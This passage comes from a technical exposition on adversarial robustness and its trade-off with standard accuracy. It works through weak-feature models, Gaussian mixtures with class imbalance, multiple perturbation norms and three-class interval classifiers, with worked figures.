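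Theorem 2.2 covers only linear classifiers, but Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, showed that ordinary training can also favour weak features in a two-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. Each input consists of many patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the true class, like a cat's ears, and many contain a weak feature that resembles noise. They proved that if there are enough weak patches, ordinary training mostly learns the weak features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the weak ones. The number of weak patches needed can be very large. In the case they analyse, a patch's contribution grows at least as fast as the cube of its strength, so one patch ten times as strong as the others counts for at least as much as a thousand of them.

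In Li and Li's data the strong features never indicate the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would be both accurate and robust. Their result is about why training does not find such a network, and it does not show that accuracy and robustness conflict at the population level.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, allow the reliable feature to be wrong. They studied a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input includes a set of labelled examples, which it uses to classify a new case without any change to its weights. In their problem, x₁ has size α, and its sign is correct with probability p. Each weak coordinate equals βy, with no noise.

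After ordinary pretraining, the network in effect adds up all the coordinates, so it is right even when x₁ is wrong if the weak coordinates together exceed α. After adversarial pretraining, it weights each coordinate by its average usefulness, and the weak coordinates outweigh x₁ only if their number exceeds (2p − 1)(α/β)². For example, if α is 20 times β and p = 0.95, the ordinary network is always right on unmodified inputs with more than 20 weak coordinates, while the adversarially pretrained network needs more than 360 to be right when x₁ is wrong.

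In the model, an ε between η and the reliability of x₁ separates the two groups of features perfectly. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that features in real datasets range gradually from useful to useless. On such data, any choice of ε would leave some borderline cases.

### The same features under a different norm

Whether x₁ is the robust feature depends on what the adversary can do. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the same distribution under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. An adversary with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can change x₁ from 1 to −1, but then it cannot change any other coordinate. If it spreads the 2 units over the weak coordinates instead, it barely changes their sum.

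With 900 weak coordinates, their sum has a mean of 90 in the direction of the true label and a standard deviation of 30. Shifting the sum by 2 against the label lowers the accuracy of the averaging rule from 99.87% to 99.83%. The accuracy of the rule that uses only x₁ falls from 95% to zero. The Bayes classifier keeps a robust accuracy of 99.3%, so standard and robust accuracy hardly conflict under this limit.

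Tramèr and Boneh then proved that no classifier can usefully resist both kinds of attack. For an ℓ∞ limit of 2η and an ℓ1 limit of 2, the average of the two robust errors is at least 50% for every classifier, and always giving the same answer already achieves 50%.

Suppose the ℓ∞ adversary reverses the weak coordinates of a positive input, and the ℓ1 adversary reverses x₁ in a negative one. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution, with x₁ distributed as in a positive input and the weak coordinates as in a negative one. The classifier must answer "positive" to withstand the first attack and "negative" to withstand the second. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the two robust errors add up to at least 100%.

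They proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts of an image. They arranged the coordinates in a grid and gave x₁ a normal distribution too, so that an adversary who can move x₁ to any of N positions can hide it among the weak coordinates. The average of the robust errors against this attack and the ℓ∞ attack is then at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

### The earlier example of Fawzi and colleagues

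Tsipras and colleagues credit the idea of an accurate but fragile feature beside a robust one to Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* uses a small problem with square images of d pixels. Each positive image contains one vertical line and each negative image one horizontal line, with line pixels at 1 and the background at 0. A small number a is then added to every pixel of the positive images and subtracted from every pixel of the negative ones.

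A person would go by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier cannot, because the vertical and horizontal lines have the same average image. It can still separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, since every line contains the same number of pixels and only the sign of a differs. But the average ℓ2 distance from an image to this classifier's decision boundary is only a√d, and Fawzi and colleagues proved that no linear classifier without errors has a larger average distance. With a = 0.1/√d, that distance is 0.1 for images of any size. Changing every pixel by a is enough to erase the difference in brightness, which is the same weakness the averaging rule has.

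For images of two by two pixels, they also gave a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line. Its formula simplifies to a product of two differences:

(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

The product is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one. Adding the same amount to all four pixels changes neither difference, so brightness doesn't affect the classifier's answer. To alter that answer, an adversary has to bring one of the differences to zero, which takes a change of ℓ2 length 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the same example, a change of length 0.1 is enough to alter the linear classifier's answer.

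Both classifiers have a standard error of zero, so accuracy and robustness are compatible in this problem. The limits that Fawzi and colleagues proved apply to linear and quadratic classifiers, and they attribute fragility to classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. Theorem 2.1 holds for any classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that the fragile feature in the line problem, the brightness of the image, is a tiny signal that is always right, while each weak coordinate in their model is noisy and often wrong. The robust feature in the line problem, the direction of the line, always reveals the class, whereas x₁ is wrong for 5% of inputs when p = 0.95, and only the weak coordinates can correct it.

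## Which assumptions of the many-weak-features model create the conflict

In the running example, with 900 weak coordinates, η = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the Bayes classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.95%. The most robust classifier uses only x₁ and has a standard accuracy of 95%. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much of this five-point gap depends on each. Accuracies below without a citation are calculated from the model's definition. For nonlinear rules, the calculations assume that the classifier first rounds x₁ to +1 or −1, so changes of less than 1 to x₁ have no effect.

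### The reliable feature has to be wrong sometimes

If p = 1, the rule that outputs x₁ has 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for every ε below 1, so there is no conflict. For smaller p, the Bayes classifier's accuracy hardly changes, because the weak coordinates alone give the right label 99.87% of the time. The most robust classifier's standard accuracy is therefore lower by about 1 − p, which is about 20 points at p = 0.8, 5 at p = 0.95 and 1 at p = 0.99.

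Ordinary training may not rely on x₁ alone, even when x₁ predicts the label perfectly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes an example with two coordinates in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. The same happens in the many-weak-features model. With p = 1 and λ = 0.1, the SVM objective from Theorem 2.2 is lowest when x₁ has a weight of 0.46 and the combined weak feature has a weight of 0.41. That classifier is right on more than 99.99% of unmodified inputs but only about 2% of inputs attacked with ε = 0.2. The solution approaches x₁ alone only as λ approaches zero. So at p = 1, a trained model's low accuracy under attack can be mistaken for evidence of a conflict that the distribution doesn't contain.

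The reliable feature can also be noisy instead of occasionally reversed. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a study of tampered training data, gives every coordinate a normal distribution, with mean y for the first and ηy for the rest. With a standard deviation of 1 and 900 weak coordinates, the Bayes classifier has 99.92% standard accuracy, and the sign of the first coordinate alone gives the right label 84.1% of the time. The conflict remains and is larger, at 16 points. The best possible robust accuracy now falls steadily as the radius grows, because each further change to the first coordinate pushes more inputs over the boundary. It is 81.6% at ε = 0.1, 78.8% at 0.2 and 69.1% at 0.5.

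### The radius has to reach the mean of the weak coordinates

In the original model, an adversary who shifts every weak coordinate by ε against the label lowers each coordinate's mean from η to η − ε. If ε < η, some of the signal remains. The most robust classifier is then the one that would be Bayes-optimal if the weak coordinates had mean η − ε without an attack, so it still uses them but gives them less weight.

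| ε | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier | Best possible robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 0.05 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.08 | 84.6% | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.09 | 76.7% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 (= η) | 66.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.15 | 15.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.2 (= 2η) | 0.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Standard and robust accuracy barely conflict when ε is half of η. Compared with the Bayes classifier, the most robust classifier loses less than 0.1 percentage points of standard accuracy and gains about one point of robust accuracy. Most of the loss in standard accuracy occurs as ε increases from 0.08 to 0.09.

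When η ≤ ε < 1, the adversary can turn the weak coordinates into noise with mean zero for both labels, so only x₁ can help predict the label. No classifier can then have robust accuracy above p, and predicting the sign of x₁ achieves p. At ε = 1 the adversary can also move x₁ to zero in both classes, so the best possible robust accuracy drops to 50%, which a constant prediction achieves.

Theorem 2.1 limits the robust accuracy of accurate classifiers. It needs a radius of at least 2η because the proof by Tsipras and colleagues relies on exchanging the two classes' weak coordinates exactly. At ε = η the theorem's formula would be false, because it would limit the Bayes classifier to a robust accuracy of 1%, and the true figure is 67%. As ε grows from η to 2η, the most robust classifier stays the same while the accurate ones lose their robustness.

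In this model, the most robust classifier must ignore the weak features once ε reaches η. This does not hold at smaller radii, or for classifiers with less than the maximum robust accuracy. For example, the rule with 96% standard accuracy and 76% robust accuracy at ε = 2η still uses the weak features. The summary in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that every adversarially robust classifier must ignore them, is therefore too broad.

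At a radius between 0.9 and 1, adversarial training with the SVM loss would drop x₁ too, because the attack can lower the linear score by more than x₁ raises it on average. Predicting the label from the sign of x₁ would still give 95% robust accuracy at these radii.

### The weak coordinates have to be numerous and nearly independent

The weak coordinates can cause a conflict only to the extent that they can correct errors made by relying on x₁. With η fixed at 0.1, correcting these errors takes several hundred weak coordinates.

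| Weak coordinates d | Accuracy of their average alone | Best standard accuracy | Robust accuracy of that best rule at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69.1% | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 96.0% | 64.8% |
| 400 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| 900 | 99.87% | 99.95% | 0.6% |

With 25 weak coordinates, the Bayes classifier almost always agrees with x₁, because their combined evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh it. With 100, the Bayes classifier gains one point of standard accuracy over x₁ and loses 30 points of robust accuracy. The conflict is real, but choosing the robust rule would lower standard accuracy by only one point.

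With a larger η, 100 weak coordinates are enough. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) uses d = 100 with η = 0.3, which gives the same η√d as the running example. Standard and robust accuracy also conflicted for the networks in this study. They were penalised during training for retaining information about their input, which one might expect to make them concentrate on x₁.

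The independence of the weak coordinates matters even more than their number. Suppose the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.1. Each coordinate's noise is then the sum of an independent part with variance 0.9 and a shared part with variance 0.1. Averaging removes the independent parts but leaves the shared one, whose standard deviation of 0.32 is about three times η. The average of all 900 coordinates is right only 62% of the time, and adding more coordinates cannot raise this above about 62.4%. The Bayes classifier therefore relies almost entirely on x₁, its standard and robust accuracy are both 95.0%, and the conflict is negligible.

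Even a correlation of 0.01 between the noise in different coordinates removes most of the conflict. The average then predicts the label correctly 82.9% of the time, and the best standard accuracy is 95.8%. The shared noise moves every coordinate in the same direction at once, as the adversary does, so the average is unreliable even without an attack.

But shared noise removes the conflict only if it moves the coordinates along the same direction as the label does. Suppose instead that half of the weak coordinates have mean ηy and the other half −ηy, while the shared noise still moves all of them together. A classifier can subtract the average of one half from the average of the other, which cancels the shared noise. The difference predicts the label with 99.92% accuracy, but an adversary can reverse it by shifting the two halves in opposite directions, so the conflict remains.

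### The adversary has to be able to change nearly all of them

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can make 900 small changes as easily as one of the same size, but under an ℓ2 limit the changes add up. Reversing all the weak coordinates takes a change of ℓ2 length 2η√d, or 6 in the running example. Reversing x₁ takes a change of 2, and a change of just over 1 is enough to flip its sign.

Under an ℓ2 limit slightly above 1, x₁ is therefore the fragile feature, as it is under the ℓ1 limit. The accuracy of the rule that uses only x₁ falls from 95% to zero. The averaging rule's accuracy falls only from 99.87% to 97.7%, because the attack shifts the average by one standard deviation and the average's mean is three standard deviations from the decision threshold. A classifier that ignores x₁ loses only 0.08 percentage points of standard accuracy, so there is hardly any conflict.

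The extent of the conflict depends on the number of weak coordinates. With η = 0.1 and d = 100, reversing the weak coordinates takes a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length as reversing x₁, and an ℓ2 attack of length 1 reduces the averaging rule to 50% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh extended their theorem on incompatible attacks from ℓ∞ and ℓ1 to other pairs of ℓp norms, one with p > 2 and one with p < 2. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the perturbation needed to reverse the weak coordinates gets smaller as d grows when measured in a norm with p > 2, and larger when p < 2. Its ℓ2 length does not change with d, so the outcome for ℓ2 attacks depends on the constants.

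They also calculated how strongly robustness to ℓ∞ attacks conflicts with robustness to small image shifts. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, they found one classifier with less than 10% robust error against ℓ∞ attacks and another with less than 10% against shifts, but any classifier's robust error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least about 42.5%.

Another way to limit the adversary is to keep it from changing some coordinates. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, argue that real attackers face such limits. For example, people may no longer see a stop sign as a stop sign if its shape is not an octagon. In their version of the model, the adversary cannot change k of the weak coordinates. The average of those k coordinates is then a second robust feature, and its accuracy exceeds 99% once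 k is at least 9/η².

With η = 0.1, that threshold is 900, which is all the weak coordinates in the running example, but protecting fewer also helps. For ε between η and 1, the adversary can erase only the unprotected coordinates, so the best possible robust accuracy with k protected coordinates equals the best standard accuracy of a model with only k weak coordinates. This is 96.0% for k = 100 and 99.2% for k = 400 (see the table above). Protecting 400 of the 900 coordinates therefore reduces the standard accuracy lost to robustness from five points to less than one.

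### The bell curves are not essential

The proof of Theorem 2.1 never uses the shape of the normal distribution. Liu makes this explicit with a version in which the weak coordinates can follow any distribution D₊ for one class and any distribution D₋ for the other. The perturbation turns each distribution into the other and leaves x₁ unchanged. In this version, if p is above 1/2, any classifier with standard accuracy above p has accuracy below p under the attack.

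Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, object to another property of the original model, that a classifier can ignore x₁ and still be almost optimal on unmodified inputs (99.87% accuracy against 99.95%). In their experiments on images, classifiers needed both robust and non-robust features for the best accuracy. They therefore propose a model with seven coordinates, each of which independently has the correct sign 80% of the time. Four have size 0.01 and are easy to reverse, and the other three have size 1.

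The Bayes classifier takes a majority vote of the seven signs and is right 96.7% of the time. A vote of the three large coordinates is right 89.6% of the time, as is a vote of the four small ones with ties broken at random. (Wang and colleagues print 94.4% for the seven and 88% for the three, from a formula that counts some mistakes more than once.) An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.02 can make all four small coordinates wrong, which is a majority of the seven, so the robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier is zero. The vote of the three large coordinates keeps its 89.6% and is the most robust rule, but its standard accuracy is 7 points below that of the Bayes classifier. The conflict can therefore arise without hundreds of coordinates or a near-perfect average.

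In both models, a single number determines both how useful a fragile feature is to a linear score and how easily the adversary overrides it. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) introduces a Block Feature Model that divides the coordinates into groups so researchers can vary usefulness and robustness systematically.

### The altered input has to keep its original label

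The remaining assumption is that an input's original label is still the correct answer after the attack. In the running example, the Bayes classifier's score is also the input's log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable "positive" is than "negative". The attack changes no weak coordinate by more than a fifth of its standard deviation, but it moves a typical positive input from a log-odds of about +21 to about −15. Under the model's distribution, the altered input is about 3.5 million times more likely to be negative than positive. It looks like one of the 5% of negative inputs whose x₁ is wrong.

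*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) bases an objection on this. It counts an altered input as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable one. Using a version of the model with a single weak coordinate, η = 3 and p = 0.9, it finds that if x₁ is wrong for a positive input, shifting the weak coordinate by 2η makes the negative label more probable. The same is true if x₁ is right, with odds of about 7 million to one for the negative label. The paper therefore calls the trade-off questionable, but acknowledges that the argument depends on its definition of an adversarial example.

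The Bayes classifier fails exactly on the altered inputs whose most probable label differs from the original label. These make up 99.4% of all inputs at ε = 0.2 and 33% at ε = 0.1. Excluding them, in line with the objection to label-changing perturbations, removes the conflict at every radius. If the label is a fact that tampering cannot change, such as whether a coin is genuine, these inputs count as errors and the five-point gap remains.

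## Unequal class sizes in Gaussian mixtures

In the many-weak-features model, the conflict between standard and robust accuracy depends on the adversary being able to reverse every coordinate except one. Dobriban and colleagues studied a simpler distribution, in which the two classes have the same shape and the features do not divide into robust and fragile ones. Standard and robust accuracy can still conflict in this distribution if one class is more common than the other.

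Each class has a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of variance 1. Positive inputs have mean μ, negative inputs have mean −μ, and a share π of inputs is positive. The adversary can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Only an input's position along the line through the two means depends on its label. The means lie at −m and m on that line, measured from their midpoint, where m = ‖μ‖.

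The Bayes classifier answers "positive" if the position is above

q/(2m), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

The number q is zero when the classes are equally common and positive when positives are the rarer class. Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the optimal robust classifier for any ε below m. It answers "positive" if the position is above

q/(2(m − ε)).

This is the Bayes classifier for a mixture in which each mean has moved towards the other by ε. In the paper's notation, μ becomes μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖). The lowest possible robust error is the Bayes error of that mixture. If ε is m or more, the adversary can make the two classes indistinguishable, and no classifier has lower robust error than one that always predicts the more common class.

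### Why a single cut is enough

The proof has to rule out every other classifier, including those with complicated decision regions. A positive input is a robust error if it lies within ε of the region the classifier labels negative. The robust error on positives is therefore the share of positives inside the negative region once that region is expanded by ε in every direction. A robust classifier needs regions that gain little probability when expanded this way.

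By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gain the least probability among regions that start with equal probability and grow by the same distance. For example, on a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, the half-space above 1.28 holds 10% of the probability, and growing it by 0.5 raises that to 22%. The same growth raises two tails of 5% each to a total of 25%, and raises a narrow interval around zero from 10% to 47%.

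We can replace any classifier's negative region with a half-space on the negative side that holds the same share of positive inputs. This keeps the standard error on positives the same and cannot raise the robust error on positives. We can replace the positive region in the same way, with a half-space on the positive side that holds the same share of negative inputs.

These two half-spaces leave no gap between them, so the new rule has an answer everywhere. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, implies that among all regions with a given share of the positives, the half-space on the negative side holds the largest share of the negatives. The new negative region therefore holds at least as many negatives as the old one, and the new positive region holds exactly as many negatives as the old positive region. The old regions together covered all the negatives, so the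 shares in the new regions add up to at least 100%, which would be impossible if there were a gap. If the half-spaces overlap, we can shrink them until they just meet, and this cannot raise either error.

The result is a single threshold whose standard and robust errors are no higher than the original classifier's. The worst attack on a threshold rule moves every positive input by ε towards the negative side and every negative input by ε towards the positive side. The rule's robust error is therefore its standard error on the mixture with each mean shifted by ε towards the other, and the threshold with the lowest robust error is the Bayes threshold of that mixture.

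Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, use a shorter argument for an ℓ∞ adversary, and it works here too. Like the proof of Theorem 2.1 for the many-weak-features model, it considers a single attack, here one that shifts each class by ε towards the other. Any classifier's robust error is at least the Bayes error of the shifted mixture, and the threshold above reaches that bound. The advantage of the isoperimetric argument is that its half-spaces do not depend on ε, so one threshold rule matches or beats the original classifier on unmodified inputs and at every radius below m.

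### Equal classes and a split of 20 to 80

If the classes are equally common, q is zero and both thresholds are at the midpoint for every ε. Standard and robust accuracy therefore do not conflict, as in the earlier example with means at −3 and 3, but robust accuracy still falls as ε grows. With m = 1, the rule has a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 30.9% at ε = 0.5. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, call this kind of loss the irreducible cost of adversarial perturbations, because even the best rule has it when the distribution is fully known.

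Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the unequal case with m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, which gives q = ln 4, or about 1.39. The Bayes threshold is 0.69, and the optimal robust threshold is twice that, 1.39.

| | Bayes classifier (threshold 0.69) | Optimal robust classifier (threshold 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Robust error | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Standard error on positives (20% of inputs) | 37.9% | 65.0% |
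| Robust error on positives | 57.7% | 81.2% |
| Standard error on negatives (80% of inputs) | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Robust error on negatives | 11.6% | 3.0% |

The best threshold under attack satisfies Frank's equation, which requires positives at a distance ε above the threshold to be as common as negatives at a distance ε below it. With ε = 0.5, a threshold of 0.69 does not satisfy it, because negatives near 0.19 are twice as common as positives near 1.19. The two are equally common only for a threshold of 1.39. The attack shifts the best threshold as much as increasing the imbalance from 4 negatives per positive to 16 would without an attack.

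The more robust rule achieves its lower overall error at the expense of the rarer class. Its robust error on positives is 81.2%, against 57.7% for the Bayes classifier. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves that in a similar mixture, both standard and robust error on the rarer class rise steadily with the imbalance. It concludes that adversarial training can leave this class less robust than ordinary training does.

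Frank observed that the boundaries of optimal robust classifiers are often within ε of the Bayes boundary, but here the threshold moves by 0.69 when ε is 0.5. In general it moves by εq/(2m(m − ε)), which is more than ε whenever q exceeds 2m(m − ε), as happens when the classes are very unequal or overlap heavily.

If the classes are far apart, the threshold barely moves. With m = 3, and π and ε as before, it moves from 0.23 to 0.28, and standard error rises by about 0.001 percentage points. Robust and standard accuracy still conflict at the population level, but the effect is too small to notice.

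### The frontier that binds every classifier

For any classifier, some threshold rule does at least as well on both errors, so the Pareto frontier consists of threshold rules alone. As the threshold increases, both errors fall until it reaches 0.69, and both rise after it passes 1.39. Between these values, standard error rises and robust error falls, so the thresholds in this range form the frontier.

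| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 0.80 | 11.3% | 20.1% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.20 | 12.7% | 18.7% |
| 1.39 (optimal robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| None (always "negative") | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Any classifier with a standard error of 12%, for instance, has a robust error of at least 19%.

The two ends of the frontier are poor choices in practice because each error changes very little near its own minimum. Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 lowers robust error by 1.7 points and raises standard error by only 0.6. Moving it from 1.20 to 1.39 lowers robust error by 0.1 points and raises standard error by 1.0.

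Minimising a weighted sum of the two errors can give a point in between, and Dobriban and colleagues extend their proof to such sums. The best rule is again a single threshold, but its value has no closed formula. With equal weights, the threshold in this example is about 0.98, which gives a standard error of 11.8% and a robust error of 19.2%.

The table also shows that, at ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier has a higher robust error than a rule that ignores the input. The optimal robust classifier's robust error is only 1.4 points lower than that rule's.

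### Which threshold training finds

Given enough data, adversarial training with the logistic loss finds the optimal robust threshold in this mixture. For a linear classifier that points along μ, the worst perturbation shifts each class by ε towards the other. Training on these perturbed inputs is therefore the same as ordinary logistic regression on a mixture whose means are closer together, which recovers that mixture's Bayes classifier.

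This contradicts a theorem in the paper by Dobriban and colleagues, which states that minimising any strictly decreasing convex loss in this mixture gives a threshold of zero, even if the classes are unequal. The proof treats the average label as zero, which is true only for equal classes. The theorem would also imply that, without an adversary, class imbalance doesn't affect the threshold in logistic regression, but it does.

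Dobriban and colleagues also compare the optimal robust classifier with one trained on inputs with added random noise. Noise makes the classes overlap more, as moving the means closer does, so training on noisy inputs also moves the threshold away from the more common class. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives the optimal robust threshold of 1.39. The paper's formula instead gives a standard deviation of 1.73. With that much noise, the Bayes error on the noisy inputs is 18.6%, the same as the optimal robust error, but the threshold is 2.77, which is much too high for the original inputs. Dobriban and colleagues stress that the amount of noise needs careful tuning.

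### When some imbalance is worse than none

The Bayes classifier's standard error is highest when the classes are equally common, and it falls as one class becomes more common because guessing that class becomes a better strategy. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the standard error of the optimal robust classifier instead rises as the classes become slightly unequal and starts to fall only when the imbalance is large.

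The mixture with m = 1 has both kinds of behaviour, depending on ε. The table gives the standard error of each rule.

| Share of the rarer class | Bayes classifier | Optimal robust classifier, ε = 0.5 | Optimal robust classifier, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 17.7% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

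At ε = 0.7, the standard error of the optimal robust classifier is highest when the rarer class makes up about 28% of inputs. This error stays above its value for equal classes until the rarer class's share drops to about 17%. By then the classifier almost always predicts the more common class, so its error is close to the share of the rarer one.

A threshold at zero has a standard error of 15.9% whatever the class shares, because it misclassifies both classes at the same rate. The optimal robust classifier is therefore less accurate than it would be with equal classes exactly when its threshold has a higher standard error than a threshold at zero.

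When the classes are only slightly unequal, standard error rises at about the same rate on either side of the Bayes threshold. A threshold at twice the Bayes value therefore has about the same standard error as a threshold of zero, and anything further out has a higher error. The optimal robust threshold is m/(m − ε) times the Bayes threshold, and this factor exceeds 2 when ε is more than half of m. The factor is 3.3 at ε = 0.7 and exactly 2 at ε = 0.5, which is why the error in the ε = 0.5 column hardly changes at first.

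Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues state the condition for an ℓ∞ adversary and for classes with any shared pattern of variances and correlations. If all coordinates are independent with the same variance, the optimal robust classifier replaces μ with a vector ν, in which every coordinate of μ has moved towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if it was smaller than ε. Slight imbalance then raises the standard error of the optimal robust classifier if and only if

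μ·ν > 2(ν·ν),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results.

The paper's worked example has μ = (1.5, 2, 4) and a variance of 3. For ε = 1.5, ν is (0, 0.5, 2.5). The left side of the condition is 11 and the right side is 13, so equal classes give the highest error. For ε = 2.5, ν is (0, 0, 1.5), the left side is 6 and the right side is 4.5, so the condition holds. The standard error then rises by only half a percentage point, from 1.0% with equal classes to 1.5% when the rarer class makes up about a tenth of inputs.

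The gap in standard accuracy between the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust one doesn't grow steadily with class imbalance either. Dobriban and colleagues write that the trade-off grows when data is imbalanced, and at ε = 0.5 the gap does rise from zero for equal classes to 0.5 points when the smaller class has a 40% share, 1.6 at 30% and 2.5 at 20%. At 10% it falls to 1.9 points, because both classifiers are approaching the one that always predicts the common class.

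### Three classes

As noted earlier, a classifier can lower its robust error by never predicting the middle of three Gaussian classes. Dobriban and colleagues also worked out when this happens. The Bayes classifier for three classes in a row uses two thresholds, predicting the negative class below the lower threshold, the middle class between the two, and the positive class above the upper threshold. They call any rule of this form a linear interval classifier.

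Theorem 5.1 gives the most robust rule of this form, provided ε is less than half the distance from the middle mean to the nearer of the other two. If the middle class is common enough, each threshold is the two-class robust threshold between the middle class and the outer class on that side. Otherwise the two thresholds coincide, and the rule separates the outer classes as if there were no middle class.

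Suppose that the means are at −1, 0 and 1, the two outer classes are equally common, and ε = 0.3. Without an adversary, the best rule never predicts the middle class if it makes up less than 23.3% of inputs. Just above that share, the rule predicts it on a very narrow interval, which widens gradually as the class becomes more common. With the adversary, the best rule does not predict the middle class until its share reaches about 41.5%, where the thresholds jump from 0 to about −1.37 and 1.37.

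| Share of the middle class | Optimal robust thresholds | Standard error, Bayes classifier | Standard error, optimal robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | both 0 | 42.2% | 50.4% |
| 42% | −1.43 and 1.43 | 42.1% | 45.0% |

One percentage point more of the middle class reduces the loss in standard accuracy from 8.2 points to 2.9.

The jump occurs because, as in the alternating-interval example, predicting a class on a narrow interval lowers robust accuracy. If the middle interval is at most 2ε wide, the adversary can make the rule misclassify every middle-class input, and it can also push inputs from the outer classes into the interval. Removing the interval lowers the robust error, so the best interval is either empty or more than 2ε wide. With two classes, the optimal threshold changes smoothly with the class shares.

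For two classes, equal sizes remove the conflict. For three they may not. If each class in this example makes up a third of inputs, the Bayes classifier has its thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard error of 41.1% and a robust error of 56.1%. The rule that never predicts the middle class has a standard error of 43.9% and a robust error of 49.5%. The statement by Dobriban and colleagues that balanced classes experience no trade-off is therefore correct only for two classes. (Their paper gives 56% as the lowest robust error of a linear interval classifier in this case, but that is the figure for the Bayes classifier.)

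Theorem 5.1 compares only linear interval classifiers. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the best of these is also the most robust of all classifiers, and they prove two partial results. The first covers every classifier that either never predicts the middle class or keeps its positive and negative regions at least 2ε apart. The second covers all classifiers, but only if the middle class is rare enough, which in this example means a share of up to 28.1%. For shares between 28.1% and 41.5%, an unusual rule not covered by the first result might be more robust than the one that ignores the middle class.

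Neither of the two-class proofs carries over to three classes. Replacing each region with a half-space fails because some classifiers have a combination of robust errors on the three classes that no linear interval classifier can match. The paper's example predicts the positive class on two separate intervals, with the middle class between them. When the middle class makes up half of the inputs, this classifier has a robust error of 71.1%, against 49.5% for the best linear interval classifier. Although it performs worse, it shows that the proof can't handle the classes one at a time.

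The shorter proof replaces the adversary with a fixed shift of each class's mean. This works for the outer classes because the worst attack moves all their inputs in the same direction. An attack on the middle class moves some inputs left and others right, which no single shift of its mean can reproduce.

As with the alternating intervals, one rule with a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier is enough to prove that a conflict exists, whether or not the conjecture is true.

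## Unequal feature variances and the choice of norm

In the last section, standard and robust accuracy did not conflict for two equally common Gaussian classes. That result relied on every coordinate having the same variance and on the adversary's perturbations being limited in the ℓ2 norm. If some features are noisier than others, or if the limit is in the ℓ∞ norm, the two accuracies can conflict even when the classes are equally common.

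Suppose the coin machine now takes two measurements of each coin. In suitable units, the first averages 2 for genuine coins and −2 for counterfeits, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two errors are independent. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so either measurement alone is enough to classify 97.7% of coins correctly.

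The Bayes classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score 2x₁ + 20x₂. For a genuine coin the score has mean 8 and standard deviation 2.83, so the classifier is right for 99.8% of coins.

An adversary who can change each measurement by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ limit) can erase the second difference but only a tenth of the first. The attack lowers the Bayes classifier's score for a genuine coin by 0.2 × (2 + 20) = 4.4. That leaves a mean of 3.6, or 1.27 standard deviations, and a robust accuracy of 89.8%. A rule that ignores the second measurement has 96.4% robust accuracy, the highest possible here, but its standard accuracy is only 97.7%. The Bayes classifier is less robust because it gives the second measurement a large weight for its precision, even though the adversary can shift that measurement by its whole mean.

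### The strongest shift and the rule that withstands it

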